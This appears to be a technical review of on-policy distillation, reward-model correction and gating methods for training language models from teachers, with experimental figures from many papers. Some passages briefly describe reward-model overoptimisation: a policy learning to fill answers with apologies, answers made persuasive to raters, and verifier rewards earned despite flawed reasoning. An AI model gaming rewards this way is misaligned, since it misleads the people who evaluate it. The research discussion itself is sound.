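The formula for the average push on a token, $p(v)[A(v)-\bar A]$, helps to explain both results. Suppose that the student gives three tokens probabilities of 60%, 35% and 5%, and that only the last is unlikely enough to count. It gets an advantage of −0.5 and the others get zero, so $\bar A = -0.025$. The pushes are then

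$$0.60 \times 0.025 = +0.015, \qquad 0.35 \times 0.025 \approx +0.009, \qquad 0.05 \times (-0.475) \approx -0.024.$$

Probability moves from the unlikely token to the likely ones. With a positive advantage it moves the other way, so unlikely tokens become more common each round and the text eventually becomes incoherent. If every token had received the same advantage, positive or negative, the pushes would all have been zero. The useful information in this method is the student's own ranking of its tokens.

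A refined version penalises unlikely tokens more heavily where the student is less certain what to write next. It averaged 35.8% on the three competition tests, compared with 22.2% for standard distillation. The untrained student scores close to that, 35.2%, with thinking switched on, which again suggests that training recovered an existing ability. Most of the gain disappeared when Ding and Zhang left out the positions where words such as "wait" and "however" were among the likely choices.

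These experiments show that some gains attributed to a teacher do not require one. But they are a poor test of whether a student can learn anything from a teacher, because the students could already solve the problems.

### Skills and facts

To test what a teacher can pass on, *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026) uses invented facts to build a student that is known to lack something. Each fact is a table that maps every pair of digits to a random third digit. Applying a table to 1234 and 5678 means looking up 1 with 5, 2 with 6 and so on, which might give 9025. Because the entries follow no rule, a model can know them only if it has learned them.

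The skill consists in combining lookups in the right order. Writing $\circ$ for a lookup, a chain and a tree with three steps are

$$((a \circ b)\circ c)\circ d \qquad\text{and}\qquad (a\circ b)\circ(c\circ d).$$

In a chain, each step uses the result of the one before. In a tree, the model has to set one result aside while it works out another. The actual tests had seven steps.

The researchers taught a student 20 tables and the use of chains, but no trees, and held out five tables. They made four teachers from copies of this student. One learned the five new tables, one learned trees using only the old tables, and one learned both. The fourth, an unchanged copy, was the control. They repeated the experiment with four base models from three families, using reverse KL on the student's own rollouts.

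Students of the teacher that knew trees solved 79.10% of trees whose shapes had appeared in neither the teacher's training nor the distillation, compared with 0.72% for students of the control teacher. Facts transferred much less well. Students of the teacher that knew the new tables correctly answered 13.12% of single lookups and 0.54% of seven-step chains. Students of the control teacher correctly answered 0.03% of single lookups.

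The choice of KL divergence explains most of this gap. When Tang and Yang switched from reverse to forward KL, accuracy on single lookups rose from 10.95% to 54.10% for Qwen3-4B and from 32.95% to 94.10% for Gemma-2-2B. Whether the student or the teacher had written the prefixes made almost no difference. As with the mismatched end markers, the student may rarely write the right answer, so reverse KL barely strengthens it. The paper's title is therefore too broad, since on-policy distillation can teach new facts with forward KL.

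Even under reverse KL, the scores may understate how many facts the students learned. A lookup counts as correct only if all four digits are right, and in one published example the student wrote 0135 instead of 8135. If errors on the digits were independent, a student that got 58% of single digits right would get about 11% of lookups right.

A test with real questions gave a similar pattern but weaker evidence. One teacher had learned the answers to 809 questions about events in 2026 and got 84.55% of them right. Its student scored 11.25% before distillation and 9.64% after. A second teacher had learned competition mathematics, and its student rose from 17.41% to 23.88% on 201 new problems. The test had no control like the one in the table experiment, so some of that 13-problem gain could have come from improvement that needs no teacher.

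### New abilities or easier access to old ones

The tree result seems to conflict with that of Cui and colleagues. They drew up to 1,024 answers from the untrained student and found that it could solve every AIME problem the distilled student could. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) also found that at most an eighth of the gain in accuracy came from problems the student had never solved in repeated attempts.

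The teachers may explain some of the difference. In Cui and colleagues' successful runs, each teacher was a version of the student trained with reinforcement learning, so it may have had few new abilities to pass on. The tree teacher had learned something that the student almost never did.

A token-level signal can also teach the student an answer it would almost never produce in one attempt. Suppose a problem has three decision points, and the student makes the right choice at each 1% of the time. It will get all three right in one attempt out of a million, so 1,024 samples would almost certainly miss the answer, and reinforcement learning on final answers would have almost no successes to learn from. But a teacher that recognises a right choice can reinforce it even when the other two are wrong.

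*Where Does the Teacher's Advantage Live?* (2026) provides direct evidence that teachers hold useful information about text that a student has written. The study let a student write its own answers but replaced some of its tokens with the teacher's choice. On problems that the teacher could solve and the student could not, accuracy rose from 6.5% to 66.6%. On the few problems that only the student could solve, it fell from 31.2% to 18.8%, though this result rests on just 16 answers. The experiment involved no training, so it measures how the teacher's tokens affect the answers, not how much a student would learn from them.

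The most direct test of whether the teacher is needed would be to try a fixed negative advantage on the tree problems, which neither Ding and Zhang nor Tang and Yang did. The fixed advantage would probably fail. One of the students that had not learned trees worked through them from left to right, as if they were chains. If working from left to right is that student's most likely choice, suppressing its unlikely tokens would make the mistake more common.

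## Can the teacher be corrected on the states the learner reaches?

DAgger improves a learner by having an expert label the states the learner reaches, but a learned teacher may label those states wrongly. To try to correct the teacher, a developer can reweight the existing labels so that examples resembling the learner's current output count for more, or collect new labels on that output. If the teacher is a language model, the developer can also train it to continue from the learner's own text. Reweighting adds no information about states missing from the old data. The other two methods can add some, but only if something more reliable than the teacher judges what happens in those states.

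### Reweighting old labels

Raters usually compare answers written by the starting policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, but the reward model later has to score answers written by the current policy, $\pi$. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrain the reward model as if the raters had compared the current policy's answers. Let $\ell$ be the reward model's loss on a comparison that $y_w$ won and $y_l$ lost. The raters' preference between two given answers does not depend on which policy wrote them, so only the probabilities of the answers change:

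$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\ell] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w\,\ell], \qquad w = \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

The factor $w$ is the *importance weight*. Suppose training has raised the probability of one answer from 0.01 to 0.20. If the other answer in the pair is as likely as before, the comparison counts 20 times as much. If the other answer has become half as likely, the comparison counts 10 times as much.

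The weights matter because a reward model cannot fit every answer equally well. Given enough varied data, a model that could represent the true reward exactly would converge to it with or without weights. With a more limited model, the weights shift accuracy towards the answers the policy now writes. Ackermann and colleagues show this in a toy problem where the policy picks points in a plane and the reward model is a network with only four hidden units. As the policy moved, the reward model became inaccurate and the policy's true reward began to fall. Reweighting the existing data made the reward model accurate near the new policy, and after three rounds the policy was close to the best possible.

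The method fails where the old data have no examples. In theory, it only requires the starting policy to give every answer some probability, which language models do, but a finite dataset can still miss rare answers. Suppose the starting policy writes a certain answer once in a billion attempts. A dataset of 280,000 comparisons will almost certainly not include it. If the current policy writes that answer half the time, the answer's weight should be 500 million, but there is no comparison to apply the weight to. A policy that has learned to fill its answers with apologies may be writing answers that are missing from the old data in this way.

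Even where examples exist, a few with large weights can dominate the training. Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound that grows in proportion to the largest weight and shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons. If the largest weight is 20, the same guarantee therefore needs about 400 times as many comparisons as it would with equal weights.

To avoid this, they flatten the weights in all their language-model experiments. They use a formula that keeps every weight below 10, then raise the result to the power 0.001. The final weight is therefore never more than about 0.25% above 1. Even without the cap, a weight of 20 would become 1.003. The weight can fall further below 1 when the policy now almost never produces the answers being compared. For example, a weight of $10^{-50}$ becomes 0.89.

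The experiments covered summaries of Reddit posts and short chatbot requests. A gold model with 8 billion parameters supplied the labels and judged the results. In each new round, the researchers retrained the reward model on the reweighted data, made the latest policy the reference for the KL penalty, and continued training. The table shows how often the gold model preferred the policy's answer to a reference answer.

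| Task and policy | Standard RLHF | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three runs, and the others are single runs. The gains on summaries are large, but the weights may have contributed little to them. In a separate single-run comparison with the smallest model, standard training scored 59.6%, two rounds 68.6% and three rounds 71.7%. Keeping the original reward model and changing only the reference for the KL penalty gave 67.5%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from letting the policy move further from its starting point, as one would expect when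 the weights are almost equal.

### New labels on the learner's answers

In iterated RLHF, the latest policy writes answers, raters compare them, and the developer retrains the reward model on the new comparisons and optimises the policy again. This is much like DAgger's loop, except that the new labels train the teacher, which here is the reward model. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) gives the usual reason for collecting new comparisons, which is that the coverage of a fixed dataset limits how efficiently any method can learn from it.

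Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested whether repeated rounds of RLHF reduce overoptimisation. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy against proxy reward models with 70 million and 160 million parameters. A 7-billion-parameter gold model stood in for the raters and labelled answers to 1,000 instructions in each of four rounds. With each round, the proxy came closer to the gold model's preferences, and the two models' scores tended to diverge less during training. But in most versions of the method the gains faded after the third round, and every version still showed some overoptimisation after the fourth.

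Training the reward model on pooled comparisons from all rounds worked much better than training it on the latest ones alone. One likely reason is that a policy restarted from the original model again produces the kinds of answers it wrote in earlier rounds. A reward model trained only on the latest answers could mislead the policy at that stage, as may have happened when McKinney and colleagues trained new policies on old reward models.

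Restarting the policy in each round was the safest choice, though it discards earlier progress. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy, it often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. They suggest that the policy may have lost too much variety for further training to improve it much. New labels can correct the reward model without undoing what the policy learned from the reward model's earlier mistakes.

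In this experiment, the gold model's labels were correct by definition, however strange the policy's answers became. Human raters may be less reliable when they judge answers that training has made persuasive, as in the study by Wen and colleagues. If the raters share the reward model's error, collecting more labels from them will reinforce it.

### Updating the reward model without new labels

R2M, a method by Huang and colleagues, updates the reward model throughout training without input from raters. The policy writes several answers to each prompt, and the reward model scores them using the policy's internal activations as well as the text. R2M then trains the reward model to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one. It changes only the final scoring layer and the part that combines the activations with the text, so the updates take little compute.

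The method improved results on separate benchmarks. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic test of chatbot answers, rose from 30.2% with a frozen reward model to 38.2%. With a smaller policy on the Reddit summaries, the win rate rose from 75.3% to 81.6%. When Huang and colleagues replaced the activations with random noise, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate fell to 26.4%. When they left the activations out and retrained only the scoring layer on its own labels, the win rate was 31.8%. They conclude that the activations add valuable new information.

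The policy's activations add no new information about what raters want, because the policy computes them from the same prompt and answer that the reward model reads, and its recent training came from the reward model's own scores. The activations can still help by giving the reward model access to what the policy learned before RLHF. Training on the reward model's own labels can also reduce random errors, because the reward model is more likely to correctly order the best and worst of several answers than two picked at random.

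Training can amplify an error that affects many answers in the same way. If the reward model overrates apologies, the most apologetic answer may become the winner, and training then widens its lead. R2M also includes a term that enlarges the differences between scores within a group. Huang and colleagues argue that this term does not favour either of two equally good answers on average, because random noise is as likely to favour one as the other. A consistent bias favours the same kind of answer each time, so it does not average out.

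After training alongside the Llama policy, the reward model matched 78.6% of recorded preferences, compared with 72.3% for the original reward model. But the test pairs came from a public dataset, so they show improvement on ordinary answers and don't measure how accurately the reward model scored the answers the policy had learned to write.

### Training the teacher on a student's text

Mathematics problems have answers that a program can check, so a developer can find out whether a teacher has continued a student's text successfully without asking a person. Ma and colleagues use this in a method called Prep-OPD, which trains the teacher before distillation begins:

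1. The untrained student, Qwen3-1.7B, answers each problem once.
2. The program cuts the answer at up to two random points between 15% and 85% of its length.
3. The teacher, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, writes eight continuations from each cut. It can't change what the student wrote.
4. A verifier gives each continuation a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
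5. Reinforcement learning makes the teacher's successful continuations more likely and its unsuccessful ones less likely.

Each continuation's update is weighted by its reward minus the average reward of the eight continuations from the same cut, divided by their standard deviation. If two of the eight are right, each right one gets a weight of +1.62 and each wrong one gets −0.54. If all eight are wrong, the update is zero, so the teacher learns nothing from prefixes it can never continue correctly.

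For comparison, Ma and colleagues gave another copy of the teacher the same number of updates on whole problems. They tested all three teachers on eight sets of mathematics problems, giving them either the problem alone or the problem with the first 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of an answer by the untrained student. The *recovery gap* is the teacher's accuracy from the problem alone minus its average accuracy over the four prefix lengths.

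| Teacher | Problem alone | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | Prefix average | Recovery gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.80% | 56.56% | 55.63% | 52.04% | 50.39% | 53.66% | 4.14 |
| Trained on whole problems | 61.60% | 58.77% | 56.39% | 51.26% | 50.18% | 54.15% | 7.45 |
| Trained on student prefixes | 60.20% | 60.15% | 57.30% | 55.59% | 53.76% | 56.70% | 3.50 |

Training the teacher on whole problems barely improved its ability to continue a student's work. The small gain came from short prefixes, and after 60% or 80% of a student's answer, this teacher did slightly worse than the original. Training on student prefixes raised accuracy at every prefix length. The teacher trained this way had its largest lead over the one trained on whole problems on the two longer prefixes, but was 1.4 points less accurate on whole problems.

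Ma and colleagues then distilled each teacher into the student. In the full method, the teacher also takes over parts of the student's rollouts during training. A *handoff* happens when the teacher's most likely next token is a word such as "Wait" or "However" and none of the student's five most likely tokens is such a word. The teacher then writes up to 256 tokens before the student resumes, at most twice per answer. Handoffs could improve the student however the teacher was prepared, so the researchers ran every teacher with and without handoffs. The untrained student averaged 22.51%.

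| Teacher | Student without handoffs | Student with handoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.96% | 45.33% |
| Trained on whole problems | 39.37% | 45.35% |
| Trained on student prefixes | 41.26% | 47.65% |

Training the teacher on whole problems raised its own accuracy by 3.8 points but did not improve the student. Compared with that teacher, one trained on student prefixes improved the student by 1.9 points without handoffs and 2.3 points with them. Handoffs contributed more than twice as much, between 5.4 and 6.4 points, so preparing the teacher accounts for the smaller part of the full method's improvement.

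The benefit of preparation is small but fairly consistent. Two further runs with handoffs gave gains of 2.2 and 2.1 points. Using the prepared teacher in two other distillation methods, one of which cuts rollouts short, added 2.0 and 1.8 points. A student with 0.6 billion parameters, whose text was not used in preparation, scored 30.80% with the same teacher, compared with 29.64% with the teacher trained on whole problems.

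Ma and colleagues tested what the prepared teacher contributes during handoffs by having it write the inserted passages while the teacher trained on whole problems scored the tokens. The student reached 46.67%, about midway between the 45.35% it reached with the whole-problem teacher in both roles and the 47.65% it reached with the prepared teacher in both. The prepared teacher's passages and its scores therefore seem to contribute about equally to the improvement.

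The verifier checks only the final answer, so a continuation that repeats the student's error about the order of 3 modulo 1000 but ends with the right digits would earn full reward. Extending the method to tasks such as essays or advice would require another judge of success, and a learned judge could be inaccurate on unfamiliar text, just like the teacher it was meant to correct.

### Changing the teacher during distillation

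A teacher can also change while the student trains, as in *VISTA* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which uses self-distillation with a teacher that is also given a reference solution. Such a teacher may favour phrases like "the reference solution", which make no sense from a student that has no reference, or penalise a valid method because the reference uses a different one.

In VISTA, the student learns from the teacher at every token, as usual. When the student's final answer is correct, the teacher also learns from the student, but only at the 16 or so positions where they disagree most. Limiting the teacher's learning to these positions keeps it from becoming a copy of the student, which would leave the student nothing to learn from it.

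With an 8-billion-parameter student, ordinary self-distillation averaged 64.8% on three competition tests. The gain from VISTA depended on which rollouts the teacher learned from.

| Rollouts used to change the teacher | Student's average |
|---|---|
| None | 64.8% |
| All | 65.8% |
| A random 60% | 65.6% |
| Only wrong answers | 64.5% |
| Only correct answers | 66.9% |

About 60% of rollouts were correct, so the random selection controls for the amount of training. About half the gain appeared without checking the answers, perhaps because a teacher closer to the student is easier to learn from. The check seems to account for the rest. However, the tests are small, and the main results and those for ordinary self-distillation both use the best checkpoint on each test, so differences of a point or two are uncertain. Students with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters gained only 0.6 and 0.7 points.

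The teacher did change in the intended direction. The share of its answers that mentioned the reference fell from 63% to 48%. On 100 student solutions that people had checked for sound reasoning, the average number of tokens to which it gave a probability of 5% or less fell from about 24 to 19. VISTA makes the teacher less likely to give low probabilities to student text that leads to a right answer, but it does not train the teacher to recover from text that has gone wrong.

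What would an ideal teacher do there? Ardywibowo, Dalal and Jiao (2026), in *A Good Self-Teacher Meets the Student Where They Are*, derive an answer. At a given prefix, let $p(v)$ be the student's probability of token $v$, and let $Q(v)$ be the student's own chance of eventually succeeding if it writes $v$. Consider a teacher with

$$q(v) = \frac{p(v)\,e^{Q(v)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1 and $\beta$ controls how far the teacher departs from the student. The teacher advantage is then $Q(v)/\beta - \log Z$. Putting this into the earlier formula for the average push on a token gives

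$$p(v)\,\bigl[A(v)-\bar A\bigr] = \frac{p(v)\,\bigl[Q(v)-\bar Q\bigr]}{\beta},$$

where $\bar Q$ is the student's average chance of success at that prefix. Apart from the constant $\beta$, this is the update that reinforcement learning would make if it knew every $Q(v)$.

The student in the earlier example has made a mistake and gives "Wait" 1% and "so" 99%. Suppose it would succeed 50% of the time after "Wait" and 10% of the time after "so". With $\beta = 0.2$, the ideal teacher gives "Wait" a probability of about 7%. That probability depends on how often this student would succeed after each word. A teacher that scored "Wait" by its own ability to finish the problem might give quite different guidance.

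$Q(v)$ is unknown in practice, because estimating it would take many student continuations from every prefix. Ardywibowo and colleagues therefore use a substitute, called JOLT. One model serves as both teacher and student, and as the teacher it receives extra information, such as a worked solution. The teacher learns from the outcomes of its own attempts, with a KL penalty for departing from the student, while the student learns from the teacher on the student's own rollouts. Since the two roles share parameters, every change to the teacher also changes the student, and the derivation no longer guarantees an improvement.

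The table gives averages over three runs for mathematics, programming, and AppWorld, a simulated set of apps that an agent operates to complete tasks.

| Training | Mathematics | Programming | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on outcomes | 68.4% | 46.1% | 62.2% |
| Ordinary self-distillation | 61.2% | 45.3% | 29.5% |
| JOLT | 72.1% | 47.6% | 51.9% |
| JOLT plus rewards for the student's outcomes | 72.6% | 49.1% | 72.1% |

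JOLT did better than ordinary self-distillation on all three. In AppWorld, though, it fell well short of reinforcement learning until the student was also rewarded for its own successes. JOLT's teacher gets rewards only in states that it reaches itself, with the help of extra information. Those rewards may be little use for judging what a student should do after it has already taken a wrong step in an app. Rewarding the student's outcomes provides evidence from such states, though it would probably help even if the teacher were perfect. The pattern was similar on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, where each method had a single run. The student succeeded in 6.6% of attempts with JOLT, 8.3% with reinforcement learning and 11.0% with both kinds of signal.

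### How often to repeat the correction

Any correction goes out of date as the learner changes. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compares schedules for collecting new labels. The policy has 9 billion parameters, and a much larger reward model takes the place of human raters. The offline method collected all its comparisons from the starting policy. A periodic method retrained the policy and its reward model from scratch after every 25,600 comparisons, using all the data collected so far. Shorter periods are known to work better, but they multiply the compute needed for retraining. The online method avoids this by updating both models slightly after every 64 comparisons.

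The best version of the online method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the offline method's result with 200,000. That version also chose which answers to compare using estimates of the reward model's uncertainty, so the tenfold reduction does not come from fresh labels alone. The paper's larger figure, a thousandfold reduction at a million comparisons, is an extrapolation.

Even with frequent labels, earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. For each pair of answers, these methods raise the probability of one and lower that of the other, using a signal for each answer proportional to $P - \tfrac12$, where $P$ is the reward model's estimate of the chance that a rater would prefer that answer. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small constant to both signals. A constant of 0.05, for example, changes signals of +0.30 and −0.30 to +0.35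 and −0.25, so training reinforces the better answer slightly more than it suppresses the worse one.

Correcting the reward model more often can also do harm. When Ackermann and colleagues retrained their reward model after every 25,000 or 50,000 samples instead of every 100,000, the policy ended with a lower gold score. They think the cause is the network that predicts the policy's expected reward. They reset this network whenever the reward model changed, and its estimates were poor until it had adapted to the new reward model.

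Prep-OPD corrects its teacher only once, on prefixes from the untrained student. The teacher then stays fixed while distillation more than doubles that student's accuracy, so by the end the student is probably making different mistakes from those in the teacher's preparation. The improvement in the smaller student suggests that the teacher's new skill carries over somewhat to unfamiliar text. A direct test would be to measure the recovery gap again on the distilled student's prefixes, then prepare the teacher again on them and see whether the student improves further.

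## Can a gate tell when to trust the teacher?

Even a teacher trained on student text will sometimes give wrong guidance. A *gate* is a rule that decides case by case whether to train on the teacher's signal. The outcome filters described earlier check the final answer once the student has finished a rollout. Most gates use other evidence, such as the teacher's confidence or how much the teacher and student disagree.

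A gate can accept wrong guidance (a false acceptance) or block good guidance, which wastes data. The learner's need for help is distinct from the teacher's ability to give it, and several gates use evidence about only one of these.

### Handing over control

Gated imitation began in robotics, where a half-trained learner may crash while collecting data. SafeDAgger, which Jiakai Zhang and Kyunghyun Cho proposed in 2016 for simulated driving, trains a second network to predict when the learner's action will differ too much from the expert's. The expert then takes over, and only those states are added to the training data. HG-DAgger, from 2018, lets a person decide when to take over and uses that person's actions as labels only while they are driving. This avoids the inconsistent labels people give when they correct a robot without controlling it. ThriftyDAgger, from 2021, hands control to a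 person when several versions of the robot's policy disagree or when a learned estimate of its chance of success is low, and it sets the thresholds to fit a limit on human attention. Diff-DAgger, a 2024 successor for diffusion-model policies, uses the policy's own training loss to detect unfamiliar situations.

These gates detect problems with the learner. They assume the expert can handle those problems, which is reasonable when the expert is a careful driver.

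He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DTDD*, apply the idea to language models, where the expert is itself a learned teacher. The student writes a whole answer, and the program divides it into segments of, for example, 256 tokens. At each position the program measures disagreement as

$$\delta = \sum_v \bar p(v)\,\bigl|\log p(v) - \log q(v)\bigr|,$$

where the sum covers the student's 16 most likely tokens and $\bar p$ is the student's probability, rescaled to add up to 1 over those tokens. At the first segment whose average exceeds a threshold, the program goes back to the start of the segment and the teacher writes the rest. The student trains by distillation on its own part and by behaviour cloning on the teacher's.

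With a base student of 1.7 billion parameters, this mainly sped up training. After 120 updates the student solved 20.8% of competition problems, compared with 14.5% for standard distillation, but both finished near 22%. The exact point of handover may not matter much, since the student reached 20.5% after the same number of updates when the teacher instead rewrote the entire answer in about 45% of rollouts. The gains were more lasting for agents that act over many turns. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, the best checkpoint's success rate rose from 76.5% to 81.3%.

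Other methods pass control between the models. He and colleagues describe Relay-OPD and DASH-OPD as temporarily letting the teacher write passages, similar to the handoffs in Prep-OPD. AdaSwitch hands over control permanently when the divergence jumps at a single token, and it reached 20.0% in the same comparison.

Divergence between teacher and student is weak evidence that the student has made a mistake. In *DiffGate*, Tiwari, Chordia and Prathosh (2026) tested how well average divergence picks out wrong answers. They measured this with *AUROC*, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher average divergence than a randomly chosen correct one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. (Robometer's 85% for ranking successes above failures was also an AUROC.) The AUROC was 0.50 and 0.49 on two sets of mathematics problems and 0.60 on a set of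 programming problems.

A divergence gate also misses mistakes that both models make. In the earlier example about the order of 3 modulo 1000, both models gave the wrong digit the highest probability. If we count only the two leading digits, $\delta$ is about 0.10 in that example, below the fixed thresholds in DTDD, which ranged from 0.2 to 0.87.

When the gate hands over to the teacher, the teacher won't necessarily do better. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the teacher was worse than the student that standard distillation produced, so handing over gave the student a worse example to learn from. Going back to the start of a segment also leaves errors from earlier segments in place, and a teacher often fails to recover from those. He and colleagues acknowledge that their trigger does not assess whether the teacher's continuation is useful.

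### The student's failures

DiffGate uses the student's success rate instead. The student makes 16 attempts at each problem and a verifier checks them. Let $p$ be the share that succeed, and let $R$ be 1 for a successful attempt and 0 for a failed one. The training signal for each token is

$$A_{\text{verifier}} + \lambda\,(1-p)^{\gamma}(1-R)\cdot 2\tanh(A/2).$$

The first term rewards attempts that did better than the group's average. $A$ is the usual teacher advantage, and $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ are constants, with $\gamma$ normally 1. The hyperbolic tangent keeps the teacher's part between −2 and 2 before weighting. If four of the 16 attempts succeed, the teacher's signal has a weight of 0.75 on the twelve failures and zero on the successes. If all 16 fail, no attempt is above average, so the verifier's term is zero and the teacher's signal has full weight.

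A student's failure shows that it needs help, so the gate relies most on the teacher for problems the student fails. The teacher may be unable to solve them too, and Tiwari and colleagues found that it was weakest on these problems. They grouped held-out programming problems by how often the untrained student solved them. On problems that the smaller student never solved in 16 attempts, the 8-billion-parameter teacher found at least one solution only 50% of the time. For the larger student's unsolved problems, the figure was 42%. On all other groups, it was 94–98%.

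The table gives the average accuracy of single attempts for students with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Each combined method had one run.

| Training | Maths, 0.6B | Maths, 1.7B | Code, 0.6B | Code, 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier only | 14.2% | 21.4% | 31.3% | 43.4% |
| Distillation only | 12.0% | 19.3% | 29.9% | 43.2% |
| Verifier, plus teacher on failures at constant weight | 11.3% | 18.7% | 31.7% | 43.8% |
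| Verifier, plus teacher on all attempts, without the tanh limit | 13.5% | 21.0% | 31.6% | 42.0% |
| DiffGate | 13.7% | 21.1% | 33.0% | 45.2% |

On mathematics, adding the teacher at a constant weight lowered the score by almost three points. DiffGate recovered most of those points but did not beat the verifier alone. The method that used the teacher everywhere did nearly as well as DiffGate on mathematics, so the evidence for this gate comes mostly from programming.

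### The teacher's confidence

*SAGE-OPD* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gates each turn of an agent separately, without a verifier. If the environment reports a failed action, the turn gets full weight. Otherwise the teacher reads the turn and its result and chooses "skip", "weak" or "strong", which give weights of 0, 0.5 and 1. The program multiplies this weight by the teacher's confidence, which is the average probability of its most likely next token. For example, a choice of "weak" at 80% confidence gives a weight of 0.4. Finally, the program rescales the weights so that the overall size of the update matches standard distillation.

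Across four pairs of models on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, the average success rate was 65.5% for standard distillation, 68.8% with the teacher's judgement alone, and 69.2% when confidence and rescaling were added. Those two additions raised the success rate by 3.7 points in each of two pairs and lowered it by 0.8 and 5.2 points in the others. Most of the average improvement seems to come from the judgement. This fits the earlier finding that a teacher could point out real mistakes in text that it continued badly. But a teacher that recognises a bad turn may still give poor token probabilities there.

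*Verify Before You Distill* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether confidence identifies the prompts on which a teacher is reliable. The teacher wrote ten answers to each of 2,400 mathematics prompts and 2,400 code prompts, and a verifier checked them. A prompt counted as reliable if at least seven of its answers were correct. Confidence separated reliable from unreliable prompts with an AUROC of 0.73 in mathematics but only 0.51 in code, which is close to chance.

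On prompts where fewer than half of the ten answers were correct, the teacher's most confident answer was wrong 84% of the time in code and 61% in mathematics. At least six of the ten answers to each of these prompts were wrong, so a random choice would also have been wrong at least 60% of the time. The mathematics figure is close to that minimum, so confidence may have helped to pick better answers there, although most of the teacher's most confident answers were still wrong.

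A teacher's probabilities can also differ sharply from the student's for reasons unrelated to the problem. *When Teachers Mislead* (Jiang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap between the two models' log-probabilities for each token with and without the prompt. If a large gap hardly changes when the prompt is removed, it probably reflects a habit of phrasing or format, and the method drops that token. With models that read images, this raised the average score from 50.5 under standard distillation to 54.0 on tests of visual understanding, and from 60.4 to 63.5 on tests of visual reasoning. The filter could also reject sound guidance late in an answer, where the student's own text may already contain everything relevant from the prompt.

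### Agreement among samples

A teacher's answer may be more trustworthy if the teacher reaches it repeatedly than if the teacher is merely confident in it. *GATES* (Stein, Huang and Goldstein, 2026) tests this with one model in two roles. The tutor sees a question and a document that helps to answer it, while the student sees only the question. The tutor answers each question eight times. If at least four answers agree, the student trains mainly on the tutor's reasoning for those answers. Otherwise training skips the question.

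The student's accuracy on 50 held-out questions rose from 46% to 54% without the gate and to 62% with it, a difference of only four questions. Its average accuracy on four public mathematics tests rose from 20.2% to 31.1% without the gate and to 35.4% with it. The comparison may understate the value of agreement, because Stein and colleagues had already removed questions on which fewer than five of eight tutor answers agreed.

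A gate based on agreement works when the tutor's wrong answers are scattered. Suppose a tutor is right 30% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over 14 wrong answers. The right answer then gets at least four of eight votes 19% of the time, and any wrong answer does so only about 0.5% of the time, so an answer that passes the gate is nearly always right. If the tutor instead gives one particular wrong answer 60% of the time, that answer gets at least four votes 83% of the time.

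The teacher's errors on a student's text may well be concentrated in this way. In the experiment with the 85 solutions, the teacher's latest continuations ended in the student's wrong answer more often than in the right one, so an agreement gate on them could easily accept the student's mistake. Stein and colleagues avoid this problem because their tutor always starts from the question.

### A verifier

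Checking the teacher's answers against the truth removes the problem of shared errors, at least for the final answer. Zhang, Sun and colleagues do this with a method called TGOPD. While the student writes four answers to a prompt, the teacher makes three attempts of its own. If at least two pass the verifier, the student trains on the teacher's signal alone. Otherwise, it trains on the verifier's reward alone, and each answer's weight is its reward minus the group's average. With one correct answer out of four, the weights are +0.75 for the correct answer and −0.25 for each of the others. If all four succeed or all four fail, the weights are zero and there is no update.

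For a teacher with true accuracy $R$ on a prompt, the gate opens with probability

$$R^3 + 3R^2(1-R).$$

The table compares this rule with two others that use five attempts.

| True accuracy | Two of three | Three of five | Five of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21.6% | 16.3% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 3.1% |
| 0.8 | 89.6% | 94.2% | 32.8% |

Three attempts give a rough decision. The gate accepts about one in five prompts on which the teacher is right 30% of the time, and rejects about one in ten on which it is right 80% of the time. The share of accepted prompts on which the teacher is usually wrong also depends on how common such prompts are. If the teacher is right 30% of the time on four-fifths of prompts and 80% of the time on the rest, it is usually wrong on almost half of the prompts the gate accepts.

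Zhang, Sun and colleagues trained students with 4 and 35 billion parameters separately on mathematics, code and instruction following. Each teacher was a copy of the student's base model that they had trained on that subject with reinforcement learning. The table gives averages over seven tests.

| Model | 4 billion | 35 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.9 | 58.7 |
| Ungated distillation | 54.6 | 62.4 |
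| TGOPD | 56.7 | 63.5 |
| Teachers | 57.6 | 64.9 |

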